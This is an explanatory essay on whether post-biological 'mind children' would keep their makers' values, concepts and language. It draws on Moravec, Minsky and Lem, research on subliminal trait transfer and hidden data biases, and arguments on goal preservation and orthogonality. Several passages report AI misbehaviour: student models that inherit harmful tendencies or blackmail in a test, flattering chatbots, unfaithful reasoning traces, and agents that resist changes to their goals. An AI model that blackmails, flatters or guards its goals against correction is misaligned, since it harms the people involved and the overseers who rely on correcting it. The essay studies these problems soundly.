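# Mind Children: Whether Post-Biological Minds Would Keep Their Makers' Values, Concepts and Language

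## Where the idea of mind children comes from

"Mind children" is the name that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave to intelligent machines that descend from humanity by culture and design instead of by genes. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) sets out the idea at book length, and the essay *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) condenses it. Mind children are post-biological, meaning that they do not run on living tissue. Their makers may design them, train them or copy them from a brain. The first makers are human, but later ones may be machines, since a machine that can design a better machine can have descendants of its own.

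Human children usually end up with a morality their parents can recognise. They also sort the world into much the same categories as their parents and speak a language their parents can mostly follow. Philosophers and evolutionary theorists have argued for decades over how much of this a mind child would keep, and whether it and its makers could still reason with each other if it kept little. Experimenters have recently joined them, but both questions remain open.

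### Culture as a second heredity

Moravec bases his case for calling machines progeny on a history of information. He says DNA holds about a billion carefully chosen bits, which Darwinian evolution found over some three billion years by trying variants and discarding the failures. Evolution then produced nervous systems that learn. Learning is faster because it stores its results in changeable connections between cells and needs no new body for each new experience. The results became cumulative when animals could show or tell one another what they had found, and information-processing machines sped the process up again. He estimates that technical society now rediscovers in years what biology took millions of years to find.

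In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) argues that people have two forms of heredity, one carried by DNA and the other passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. He holds that the cultural form already contains far more information, but it has always needed living people to carry it. Intelligent robots would end that dependence once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, because culture could then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec calls this change a "genetic takeover" that leaves human DNA "out of a job".

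On this view, what someone receives makes them an heir, and the medium that carries it hardly matters. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he compared the step from DNA to machinery with the step from vinyl records to compact discs, which changed the disc but kept the music. Moravec also predicted when machines would match the brain, though the argument about heredity does not depend on the dates. The retina does the work of about a billion computer instructions a second, and multiplying by ten thousand gives ten trillion for the whole brain. With computing power per dollar rising a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach that figure a little over twenty years after 1989 and personal computers to reach it in forty.

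The comparison with music is weaker than it looks because it depends on the tune staying the same. A compact disc carries the old music because engineers copy it exactly, but Moravec expected his machines to rewrite what they inherited, and to do so quickly. Comparing the amounts of genetic and cultural information does not help much either. A small part of the genetic inheritance might account for much of what people care about (pain, hunger, attachment to their young), and a machine could hold every library on Earth without having any of that. Even if the machines descend from human culture, the claim that they would be like human beings needs a separate argument.

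*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) traces the structure of Moravec's vision to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a divide between mind and body, distress at the body's failure, then a glorious new world that people enter by leaving the body behind. That ancestry does not refute him, but it may explain why he tends to present the end of the human form as a fulfilment. It is also a reason to consider what the heirs would be like separately from whether to welcome them.

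### Heirs who replace the family

Moravec's 1988 book also describes a darker future, in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The word "usurped" implies that the machines take something humans did not mean to give them, though Moravec also compares present machines to newborns in need of parental care. Blumberg's *Hans Moravec's Mind Children*, course notes from Brown University, quotes a passage from the book's prologue in which Moravec asks whether human minds will also be "lost in the coup" and answers, "Perhaps not."

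Seven years later, in an interview with *Wired* that Elon University excerpts, Moravec sounded more reassuring. He called robots a continuation of humanity and said they would no more mean its extinction than new children mean the extinction of the adults before them. But in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) granted that robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly", and advised humanity to give its offspring every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

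Moravec's best-known remark on communication reflects the same tension. He wrote that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it staring stupidly at ultra-intelligent machines that were trying to describe their discoveries in "baby-talk that we can understand". This reverses the usual direction of baby-talk, since the children use it on their parents. The image is gloomy, but it assumes that the machines have enough goodwill to want to explain themselves, and that some of what they know can be translated into human words. Moravec's remedy was for people to join the machines by moving their minds into computers, where those minds would soon start editing themselves.

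Moravec's most quoted sentence on the subject is a reassuring one. In its popular version, from the description of his book *Robot* (1999), intelligent machines will grow from us, "learn our skills, and share our goals and values", and so count as children of our minds. An older version, in his 1991 essay, describes machines that develop alongside people and pick up their skills, "sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values". Both versions say the machines will share our goals, but the older one says only that our values will shape them, which could happen without the machines adopting those values. The 1991 version also covers only machines that are still developing among people, not their successors.

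Moravec's other texts favour the narrower reading. In the 1998 interview with Robot Books, he said that the first generations of robots "start with our values, skills and dreams" and take them much further. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, describes how the influence of those values might fade. Robot-run companies on Earth would have built-in laws, an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's rules for fictional robots, and human voters would keep those laws in force. Companies that lost their ties to Earth would go on altering themselves without voters to direct them, and the laws would matter less and less. He thought some decency would survive, since immortal beings with vast memories have good reason to protect their reputations. But if values last because they are useful, any match with human values might be a coincidence. By 2000 Moravec was dividing machines into "tame" intelligences,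 which could support people for a while, and "wild" ones, to which he thought the future belonged. The famous sentence is best read as a claim about what mind children start with, and it doesn't support the idea that they would keep it.

### Minsky's children and Lem's silent machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field, took up Moravec's phrase in *Scientific American*. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, expected people to replace worn-out parts of the body and then of the brain until they had turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". Robots will inherit the Earth, he concluded, but "they will be our children". Yet he also asked what mind children should know, how many of them to make, and who should decide their attributes, and he thought that no popular ethical system had shown itself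 able to face even the problems people already have. Moravec mostly left such matters to competition and evolution, whereas Minsky's questions treat the character of the children as something that somebody chooses. (The economist Robin Hanson later used the phrase too, in asking how far descendants' values should concern us.)

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a much colder parting before either of them. The first part of *Golem XIV* came out in 1973, and a complete English translation followed in 1985. In the story, the Pentagon builds a series of supercomputers to help it fight wars, but the last two lose interest in war. One, Honest Annie, stops communicating with people, as Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021) recounts. The other, Golem, lectures to human audiences for a time. It complains that simplifying its ideas for them loses what it had come to say, and eventually it also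 falls silent. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem asks readers to take Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek", and he rejects Golem's verdict that human emotions are redundant. But he was serious about the idea that intellect can exist without a personality. Golem can adopt a character when it chooses, but any character would constrain its mind.

### Values, concepts and language

These stories mix three kinds of divergence that can occur separately. Minds can come to differ in their values (what they care about and act for), their concepts (how they sort the world and what distinctions they draw), or their language (the signs they use and what they mean by them).

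Two sisters inherit a meadow. One wants to sell it to a builder, and the other wants to keep it for the orchids. They differ only in their values. They agree on what a meadow is, what the houses would sell for and what would happen to the orchids, and each understands everything the other says.

Two people can share aims and a language but use different concepts. Suppose two forecasters at a weather station both want to predict tomorrow's weather correctly, and both use "rain by noon" to mean what the public means by it. The younger sorts skies by the cloud types in the manual, while the older, after forty years, sorts them by a pattern that cuts across those types and that she has never named.

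In another case, the night nurses on a hospital ward have shortened their handover notes, year by year, until the day staff cannot read them. Both shifts care about the same patients and recognise the same symptoms. Only the language has changed, so a glossary would solve the problem.

These differences have different causes and need different remedies. Teaching may close a gap in concepts, if the pupil is capable of learning them. The sisters could spend a year teaching each other and writing glossaries and still need to persuade each other, strike a bargain or go to court. One divergence often leads to another. A forecaster who needs to talk about her unnamed pattern will coin a word for it or extend the meaning of an old one, and a newcomer who doesn't understand the word may not know at first whether a definition would be enough.

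Moravec's machines resort to baby-talk mainly because people lack the concepts to understand their discoveries. The machines still use human language as well as they can. Golem's lectures fail in a similar way. Annie's silence is harder to explain. She may have nothing that human words can express, or she may have plenty she could tell people but not want to, and an observer could not tell which from the silence alone. The usurpation in *Mind Children* does not require the machines to diverge from people. Human conquerors have displaced other people while sharing many of their values, and machines with human ambitions could do the same.

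The distinction also limits what an observer can infer. Text that nobody can read may be no stranger than the nurses' notes, and a machine that writes excellent English has mastered the language but may or may not share its makers' values.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the experimental evidence on these questions comes from language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. It is first trained to predict text. Software cuts human writing into tokens, each about as long as a word or part of one, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Formally, it lowers the average penalty,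 −log *p*(next token | text so far), over an enormous body of writing. The penalty is about 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

The network learns whatever grammar or moral code it acquires because this helps it predict what people wrote, not because anyone programmed it in. This is close to the kind of cultural heredity Moravec had in mind, except that machines learned from human writing first. He expected robots to spend decades learning to see and move before a fourth generation, due between 2030 and 2040, understood human languages.

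A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a document, but it will not reliably answer a question. Developers therefore train it further, partly on sample answers to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results without showing it the steps to copy. Moravec described a simple version in 1991. In his example, a kitchen robot keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef. A "pain" program lowers the weight on whatever the robot has just been doing, a "pleasure" program raises the weights when things go well, and eventually the robot switches to its other hand without being told to. A language model might be given a math problem. It writes many attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely. For tasks without a checkable answer, the reward can come from people's ratings or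 from a second network trained to predict them.

The prediction stage keeps the model close to the way people write, but the stage that rewards correct answers does not. An attempt in garbled half-English that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a clear one, unless the developers also train the model to write readable prose.

Where this garbling happens, much of it is in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. The model may try a method, find a mistake and start again before the user sees a reply. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can work through a calculation over thousands of tokens when a single pass through the network would not be enough. Researchers read these traces to learn how a model reached its answer, but they need to take some care. Training shaped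 the trace as it shaped everything else the model writes, and a trace can help produce a correct answer without being a full or faithful account of the computation behind it.

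## How values change from one generation of minds to the next

Developers usually train a new language model from scratch, so they have to instill the values again. Over many generations, this can lead to value drift, a change in what a line of minds cares about. Drift can happen because parents fail to pass on a value, because minds without the value multiply faster, or because minds rewrite themselves.

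### Small losses and exact copies

Suppose that each value a mind holds has a 0.99 probability of surviving into the next generation. The chance that it survives *n* generations is then 0.99ⁿ. About half of the original values would be lost after 69 generations, and about 37% would remain after a hundred. A morality that works only if all its parts survive is much less likely to last. If it needs ten values, and each survives or fails independently, the chance that all ten survive a hundred generations is about 1 in 23,000.

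The result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 0.999 per generation, about 90% of the values survive. The calculation also assumes that lost values never return, which fits present language models poorly because each new one learns directly from a vast amount of human writing. Robin Hanson likewise argues that AIs inherit human cultural traits. If a lost value had even a 5% chance of returning in each generation, the share of values that survive would level off at 83%. This protection would weaken if later models learned mostly from text that earlier models wrote.

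Digital copying is exact, and makers can check for errors. A developer can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of a file, for both the original and the copy, and discard any copy whose number differs. With such checks, a hundred generations of copying make no practical difference. But a copy has the same limits as its original, and developers replace models because they want better ones. The numbers inside the replacement differ throughout, so a checksum can't show whether its values have changed. The makers have to test its behaviour instead, which will reveal the changes they thought to look for but may miss others. Even an exact copy can go wrong in a new setting if its values are defined in terms of outdated concepts.

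### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train a new model, the student, to match the output of an older one, the teacher. This procedure is known as distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to have a favourite animal or tree, then had it generate only numbers. They trained a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers. *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the paper, reports that the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed to the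 student through computer code. In a more worrying version, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it had harmful tendencies. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, but the student still produced harmful outputs.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and some mathematics suggests why. A network starts as a set of random numbers, its initialisation, which training adjusts. If the teacher differs from the student by a small shift Δ in those numbers, their outputs on any set of prompts differ by roughly *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each number. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own shift is |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on number sequences pulls the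 student towards the teacher generally, and the student may also pick up the teacher's fondness for owls. When the two networks start from different random numbers, the gap between them is no longer small and the argument fails.

Cloud's teacher, though, got its trait from an instruction, with no change to its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed quantity added to the network's internal activity. When they removed that vector from the teacher while it generated numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the vector to a teacher with no instruction was enough to pass the trait on. For some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, the vector was too weak to change the model's stated preference, and students didn't acquire a preference for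 those animals.

Other researchers doubted that the effect was robust. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) traced it to LoRA, an efficient training method that freezes the network and trains a small add-on. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained the whole network. The effect also depended on the wording of the standing instructions. A student trained under the Qwen model's default instructions named the wolf in 50% of its answers when tested under the same instructions, but in only 13% when the researchers left them out. The untrained model named the wolf in 9% of its answers.

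The newest results support parts of both accounts. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got the effect while training a whole network, though a small one with 160 million adjustable numbers. They also got it between models with different initialisations, so a shared origin isn't necessary, though it helps a great deal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and among those the median gain was 35.3 percentage points. With a different initialisation and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points. Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When the team replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in these small models,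 but only 5% to 36% remained in a second family of models.

Students can also inherit traits imprecisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours, and found that students tended to move towards the teacher's trait and also towards similar ones. This hardly matters for a favourite animal, but a student that acquired something similar to honesty would be harder to assess.

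These results show that reading the training data and finding nothing wrong is not a sufficient check. They fall far short of showing that a morality can be lost through number lists, because the traits are mostly simple and the effect is weak between networks that start out different, as successive generations usually do.

### Inherited habits that filtering does not remove

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a more realistic case. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage at which a model learns to imitate sample answers. The researchers took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and trained it on 10,000 prompts, using the same prompts in every run but answers from different teachers.

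Two of the student's odd habits depended on the source of its training answers. When the answers came from a larger relative, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student doubted that the year was 2026 and blackmailed people in a highly contrived test. It did neither when the answers came from the training set of Olmo, an open model from another developer. A third trait, a tendency to express distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on the source.

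The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the teachers' answers mentioned a date. Replacing the answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the confusion about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the remaining answers still carried faint traces of the habit, which the student picked up unless competing examples displaced it. The researchers counted this as evidence against subliminal learning because the two Gemini models had different initialisations. Tang and colleagues' results make that inference a little less secure, but the effects they found between unrelated networks were mostly small.

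Makers have some defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to identify and block the transfer of preferences for particular animals without harming performance on the task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes penalising a student model for moving away from its starting point early in training, which substantially reduced the unwanted traits and kept much of what the student was supposed to learn. But in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) cite earlier work in which no tested method of screening the data reliably detected or removed a hidden bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their own method compares the data with clean examples to identify the likely topic of the bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they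 knew which model was the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't.

Developers who train a successor normally know which model taught it, which makes checking easier. But the biases in these tests were named ones that researchers had planted. A gradual change in how a model weighs loyalty against candour might not match any topic on a list. The argument that makers can check for errors therefore holds well for copies but only partly for successors.

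### When indifferent minds copy faster

A population's values can change even if every parent hands its own on perfectly. George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two effects. Give each mind *i* a number *z*ᵢ for how much it cares about its makers, and let *w*ᵢ be the number of successors it leaves. Then

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ) + E(*w*ᵢ Δ*z*ᵢ)

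On the left, w̄ is the average number of successors and Δz̄ is the change in average caring from one generation to the next. The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if minds that care more leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The last term measures transmission. Δ*z*ᵢ is the difference in caring between a parent and the average of its successors, and E averages this over all parents, giving more weight to those with more successors. This term includes copying errors, bad teaching and deliberate changes. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any population, but it can't predict anything without values for its terms.

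For example, two lineages might start out equally common. Members of one care about their makers (*z* = 1) and leave one successor each. Members of the other are indifferent (*z* = 0) and copy 10% faster, leaving 1.1 each. The average number of successors is 1.05, and the covariance is 0.5 − (1.05 × 0.5) = −0.025. Copying is faithful, so the transmission term is zero. Dividing the covariance by 1.05 gives a change of −0.024, so the caring share falls from 50% to 47.6%. The ratio of indifferent to caring minds grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After ten generations the caring share is 28%. After 50 the ratio is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, and the caring share is 0.8%.

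Adding the earlier transmission loss, so that 1% of the caring lineage's successors turn out indifferent, changes the last term from zero to −0.005. In the first generation, selection lowers the share of caring minds five times as much as imperfect teaching does. Starting with a higher share only delays the decline. If 99% of minds cared at first, 46% would still care after 50 generations and under 1% after a hundred.

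The 10% advantage is an invented figure, and the model keeps it fixed for 50 generations. The result also depends on caring itself slowing a lineage's copying, and on nobody noticing or intervening. The makers could cancel the advantage by finding and deleting one indifferent copy in every eleven each generation, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If they deleted a larger share, the caring lineage would gain ground. The process would also stop if a rule gave every lineage the same copying rate, or if customers preferred machines that cared. A limit on the total number of minds would not help if it affected both lineages equally.

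That last condition may nearly hold today. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that people select AI systems for usefulness, whereas natural selection favored organisms that could survive and reproduce on their own. Organisms had to compete for resources, so they evolved selfishness and a drive for dominance. AI systems spread by satisfying their users, so Heylighen thinks they are more likely to be servile than selfish or domineering, as when chatbots flatter people and confirm their delusions.

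He is right that selection doesn't inherently favor selfish machines. But his conclusion that we need not fear a machine's appetite for power holds only if people keep doing the selecting and can see what they are selecting. A customer can tell whether an answer is pleasing more easily than whether the system that gave it cares about anyone. The covariance could also turn negative without any machine wanting power if, for instance, firms whose models refuse harmful but profitable work lose business to firms whose models accept it. Moravec's "wild" machines, beyond the reach of human voters and buyers, would face conditions much closer to natural selection.

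### The person who edited boredom

Moravec's uploaded person can become someone else even without rivals or copying errors. *After Life* follows a person whose mind has moved into a computer and who then speeds it up a thousandfold. The person now has time to work out whether a falling cup is worth catching before it lands, and to read a whole book on etiquette in the middle of an awkward moment.

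The person also has a great deal of time to be bored. Moravec describes boredom as a mechanism that stops people from wasting effort, but limits attention, and therefore intelligence, if it acts too soon. So the person delays boredom longer than even the most single-minded human scholar could. The person becomes comfortable working on long problems with endless side-tracks, which soon require more short-term memory. Long-term memory also has to grow, because a month now holds more than 80 years of experience. Later, the person exchanges memories with other people, until most of what the person remembers happened to somebody else.

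Each of these edits is a sensible response to the one before, but nobody chose their combined effect. To a person running at full speed, an hour's dinner with a friend who still has a biological brain feels like nearly six weeks. The person could slow down for the evening, but would lose all that thinking time, and now finds thinking more absorbing than the original did. Their fondness for old friends could therefore fade even though nobody edited it.

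An upload that edits its own mind may approve of each change, but that is a weak safeguard because all the previous changes have already shaped its judgment. A stronger test would be to ask the original. Moravec allows for stored copies, so the upload could wake an early one every few edits and ask whether it still approved of the direction of the changes. However, the copy might lack the experience to judge, and the test would only work if the later self cared about the copy's answer.

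### Whether an agent would protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known reason to expect less drift than this. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that an agent judges every plan by its current goals, including a plan to change them. He imagined an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the present one resists because it counts burnt books as a loss. More generally, a successor that shares an agent's goals will normally achieve more of them than an equally capable successor that doesn't. Omohundro allowed some exceptions, such as an agent so short of resources that storing its goals becomes a burden.

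"Equally capable" matters because Moravec's upload gains ability with every edit. Suppose each change doubles an agent's ability but diverts a tenth of its effort from its present goal to something new. By its present standards the agent gains from the change, since 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. An agent that starts with a single goal and makes ten such changes has 1,024 times the ability and still spends 35% of its effort on that goal, so it achieves over 350 times as much of what it originally wanted. The original agent has every reason to be pleased, provided the other 65% does no harm. Omohundro's argument thus gives an agent reason to protect what it wants to achieve, but a descendant could achieve it while mostly caring about other things.

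The argument also depends on the agent having definite goals, and Heylighen gives a reason to doubt that evolved minds do. He traces human values to what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it does harm. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Evolution built up layers of such mechanisms, from pain to social norms. These work on different problems and time scales and often conflict, and Heylighen holds that no single measure of value combines them.

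Boredom, as Moravec describes it, fits this account well. It is one selector among many, competing with curiosity, ambition and the wish for company. When the upload weakens its boredom, the balance among the others shifts. Whichever of them was strongest at the time of the edit can lead the upload to strengthen it further, and the upload has no overall goal that would prevent this.

Vague goals cause a different difficulty. Someone who wants "to be good company" could become wittier or become a better listener, and either might count as a way of being good company. Protecting the goal rules out neither, yet a long series of such choices could lead to very different people. If the preferences run in a circle, with patience over curiosity, curiosity over sociability and sociability over patience, then every change can look like an improvement and the agent may end up where it began. Omohundro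 expected agents to tidy up inconsistencies like this because they waste resources. But a circle can be broken in more than one place, and the agent's existing preferences don't settle where. (Whether greater intelligence would guide all such choices towards one morality, as believers in moral convergence hold, is a separate question.)

Heylighen goes further and argues that no realistic agent could compute a complete measure of value. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, far too many to score. But an agent can act on its values without scoring every option. Chess has about 10⁸⁸ possible games by his own estimate, and chess programs still play to win without examining them all. Similarly, a father can refuse a drug that would make him hate his children even if he could never rank every possible life. Omohundro's argument probably does apply to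 agents with vague and inconsistent values when the proposed change is large and clearly bad by their present standards. It gives little reason to expect them to resist a series of small changes that each look harmless, which is the problem Moravec's upload faces.

Heylighen thinks present language models have acquired preferences but no inherent drive to maintain themselves. If so, they wouldn't resist developers' attempts to correct their values, but they wouldn't guard those values against drift either. Some may still act as though they were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's researchers attributed the blackmail in their test to Gemini's readiness to play a role, and a model could learn to play a character under threat without any drive to survive.

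### How far machines already make machines

These mechanisms would matter more if machines were taking over the work of making new minds, and machines already do part of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, with people still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research as a whole.

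By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, so people were still part of the process. His remark and the October report can both be true, since AI may contribute a great deal to the research without yet making it much faster overall. Specialists disagree about what comes next. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes some observers who expect full automation and others who see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

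Figures about code are an imperfect guide to who shapes a new model's values. A few hundred sample answers can change a model's character, while a program that speeds up training may not affect it. In an earlier update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seemed to come from text prediction combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warned that this might not hold for other model families. Where it does hold, an older model that supplies the sample answers does much to shape the new model's values, even if people approve every line of the code.

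## Whether greater intelligence leads to the same morality

A mind that edits itself will keep facing choices that its present values do not settle. Believers in moral convergence expect intelligence to settle them, because they think sufficiently intelligent and informed minds would reach the same morality, whatever they valued at first. If they are right, value drift would do little lasting damage, since a descendant that lost a moral insight could find it again, as a mathematician can rediscover a lost proof.

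### The case for convergence

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues from history in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*. Forty thousand years ago, he writes, people lived in tribes of a few hundred that were more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have essentially the same genes but live fairly peacefully in societies that span a continent. Hall credits better ideas for the change and concludes that people improved "mostly because we have gotten smarter". He regards ethics, like science, as wisdom gathered by many people over generations. Machines could absorb all of it, along with game theory, history and economics, and they need not have sexual jealousy or the human tendency to obey authority against conscience. He thinks these "mind children" stand a very good chance of being morally better than their makers.

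Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares such truths with those of mathematics, and gives humans and AI "a decent chance" of agreeing on values if the comparison is right. A machine that had never met a human could prove that there are infinitely many primes, and perhaps it could also discover that cruelty is wrong. The argument needs three premises:

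1. There is one set of moral truths, the same for every mind.
2. A sufficiently intelligent and informed mind would discover them.
3. A mind that knew them would act on them.

Even if all three hold, mind children might not keep their makers' values. As *Against Coercion* points out, such an AI would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. If people are badly wrong about a moral question, their mind children would therefore disagree with them.

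The argument from cooperation does not depend on moral truths. Suppose two agents earn 3 points each whenever they deal honestly. One that cheats an honest partner gets 5, but the partner never trusts it again, and both then get 1 a round. If the chance of another round is always *p*, an agent that stays honest earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, and one that cheats earns 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Honesty earns at least as many points as cheating whenever *p* is one half or more. Hall cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which a program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating with other "nice" programs. Moravec's point about immortal beings and their reputations applies here, since machines with no natural lifespan could expect to meet again many times.

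### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis conflicts with all of this. Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be paired with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. A chess program illustrates the idea, because if a programmer reverses the sign of the score it maximises, the same search will find losing moves instead of winning ones.

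The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting grains of sand, so intelligence doesn't guarantee morality. But the thesis doesn't establish how likely any particular goal is. Bostrom himself thinks that a mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives, and that competent designers could make a machine's goals predictable. Anyone who expects mind children to diverge from their makers' values needs a further argument about how people will make them.

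Some writers think language models are already evidence against the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) draws that conclusion from how models handle dilemmas from science fiction, and suggests that general intelligence naturally brings common sense. Well-behaved models may make a paperclip disaster less likely, but they cannot refute the thesis, which is a claim about what is possible. Heylighen argues more narrowly that the thesis does not apply to language models, because they absorb knowledge and values together from human text. He says a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible answer. This may well describe what text prediction does by default, but further training can change the default, and the misaligned teacher models in the subliminal learning experiments had also learned from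 human text.

### Whether knowledge made people better

Hall's history can't show what greater knowledge would do to a mind without human feelings and needs. If human genes barely changed in forty thousand years, inborn intelligence probably barely changed either, so "smarter" has to mean better informed. Everyone who acquired the new knowledge also felt pain, depended on other people and, in most cases, loved their children.

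Suppose villagers burn a woman because they think her spells ruined the harvest. When they learn that a fungus ruined it, they stop burning people for witchcraft. The knowledge improved their behaviour because they were already reluctant to burn innocent people. A mind that cared only about the harvest would also stop, but it would start again if it learned that burning people killed the fungus.

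Hall also notes that criminality falls as IQ rises. But career criminals are mostly poor as well, as he says, and clever ones may be better at avoiding arrest. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses examples of highly intelligent people to suggest that intelligence has no strong effect on ethics, though a few chosen examples can't settle the matter either.

One of Hall's own examples counts against his argument. Psychologists at Newcastle University ran an honesty box for coffee and decorated the price list with a picture of eyes in some weeks and flowers in others. They collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes. The coffee drinkers seem to have paid more because they felt watched, not because they had learned anything new about ethics. That feeling is useful to a social animal but need not occur in a machine.

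### Parties too weak to matter

The calculation about honesty changes when one side doesn't need the other. Suppose the stronger agent still gets 3 a round from honest dealing and 5 from cheating, but can take 4 a round by force once trust has gone. Cheating then gains it more than honesty does, however likely the two are to meet again. Hall concedes a similar point when he says that differences in ability could be much larger among AIs than among humans, and that this might remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

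He finds reassurance in comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while Joe next door can make only one of either. The worker spends an eight-hour day on widgets, Joe spends his on doohickeys, and they swap 12 widgets for eight doohickeys. Compared with making those goods themselves, the worker saves half an hour and Joe saves four hours.

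If the skilled worker were replaced by a machine a thousand times as fast, the same swap would save the machine only 1.8 seconds in return for Joe's whole working day. The machine would have no reason to trade with Joe if making the deal took longer than that, or if it had a better use for his land and electricity. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than working alone, not that it is better than robbery.

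Hall expects honest machines to keep track of each other and avoid cheats, so other machines might punish one that treated people badly. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let others verify this, to win their trust. That would be convergence on one part of morality. But a good reputation can have a narrow scope. A butcher who pays his suppliers on time has excellent credit, however he treats his pigs. Machines might likewise trust one that keeps its word to them but treats people badly.

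### Knowing what is right and not caring

Even if the realists are correct and a machine discovers that breaking promises is wrong, it might still break them. Philosophers disagree about whether it could believe this and have no motivation to keep its promises. Motivational internalists think that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it. If a man calls lying wrong but feels no reluctance to lie, an internalist concludes that he does not really believe what he says. Externalists think he may believe it completely and not care. In their view, moral beliefs motivate people only with the help of a separate desire, such as the wish to do right, which most humans happen to have.

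Externalism allows for a highly intelligent machine that knows right from wrong and ignores it. Internalism supports convergence less than it seems to. An internalist can say that the machine has only learned to predict what people call wrong, without judging anything wrong itself, and prediction may be all it needs to pursue its own ends. Even a sincere judgement may bring too little motivation, as when someone believes they ought to give to charity but wants a new car more.

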